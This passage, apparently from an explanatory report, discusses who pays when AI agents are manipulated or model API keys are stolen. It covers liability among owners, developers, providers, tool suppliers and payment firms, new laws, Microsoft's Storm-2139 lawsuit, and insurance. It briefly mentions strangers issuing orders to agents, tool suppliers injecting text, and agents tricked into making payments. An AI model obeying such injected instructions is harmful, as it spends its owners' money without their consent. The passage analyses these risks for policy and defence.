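An owner who has to pay the provider or the bank may still try to recover the money from someone else. Several parties could have prevented the loss:

| Party | Argument for making it pay | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Chooses what the agent can access and whether to approve payments | Often can't see the attack, and may have followed the provider's own advice |
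| Agent's developer | Sets the defaults and decides whether strangers can give orders | May give the software away and have no control over how people run it |
| Model provider | Runs the meter and can compare usage across accounts | Often can't tell theft from growth, and some customers would make false claims |
| Tool supplier | Controls the text that its tool returns | A malicious supplier will disappear, and an honest one may not know that its tool is compromised |
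| Payment firm | Can delay a payment and see complaints about the recipient | The order may look completely normal |

When keys are stolen, the strongest case is for making the model provider pay, at least for losses after an obvious jump in usage. The provider can stop the calls within minutes, while the owner may not know anything is wrong. The case is even stronger when the provider's own change created the risk, as with the Google Maps keys. A refund may also cost the provider less than the billed amount, if it charges well above the cost of the computing.

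The developer of an agent bears more responsibility when a stranger gives the agent instructions. For example, only Bankr could have kept its block on Grok's replies in place. But many developers disclaim liability in their licences, and US courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, so owners may have little chance of compensation unless their contract gives them more protection.

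New rules for AI only partly fill this gap. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they weren't careless or that someone else was at fault. An EU directive that treats software as a product applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, and makes manufacturers liable for some damage even if they weren't at fault. It covers injuries, property damage and lost data, but not a large bill on its own.

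Sanctions can also work without a court, as the blocklists of open mail relays did. App stores and tool directories could remove careless suppliers, though that wouldn't repay the victims.

### Suing the thieves, and insuring against them

The thief is the obvious person to bill but is usually hard to find. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia over a group it calls Storm-2139. The group had collected customers' keys for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, some of them from public websites, and built software that let others use the models through a proxy. Some users generated sexual images of celebrities, which Microsoft's safety rules prohibit.

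The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. Members then began to blame one another, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to name other members. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the US but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

Microsoft divided the group into makers, suppliers and users of the tools, so its case reached beyond the original theft. The case probably made this service harder to run. But few victims could afford a similar one, and a judgment against someone in Iran wouldn't recover much money. Even after a successful prosecution like that of Parks, victims may get back only part of their loss.

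Insurance can cover some of these bills. Coalition, an American insurer, has offered "service fraud" cover for charges a company incurs when an outsider fraudulently uses its phone or cloud services. This would seem to include stolen model access, depending on the policy's wording. A policy with a $100,000 limit would cover the Mexican developers' bill, minus any deductible, but only a sixth of a $600,000 loss like METR's.

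Cover for a payment by a tricked agent is less certain. US courts have disagreed about whether insurance covers money that employees send because of a fake email. In 2016, one appeals court decided that the oil company Apache's "computer fraud" insurance didn't cover such a loss, because the email was only incidental to a payment that employees had approved. In 2018, another court ruled for Medidata, a software company that lost $4.8 million. When an agent pays, no employee approves the transfer, which might make "computer fraud" easier to prove. An insurer could still argue that the company had authorised its agent to pay.
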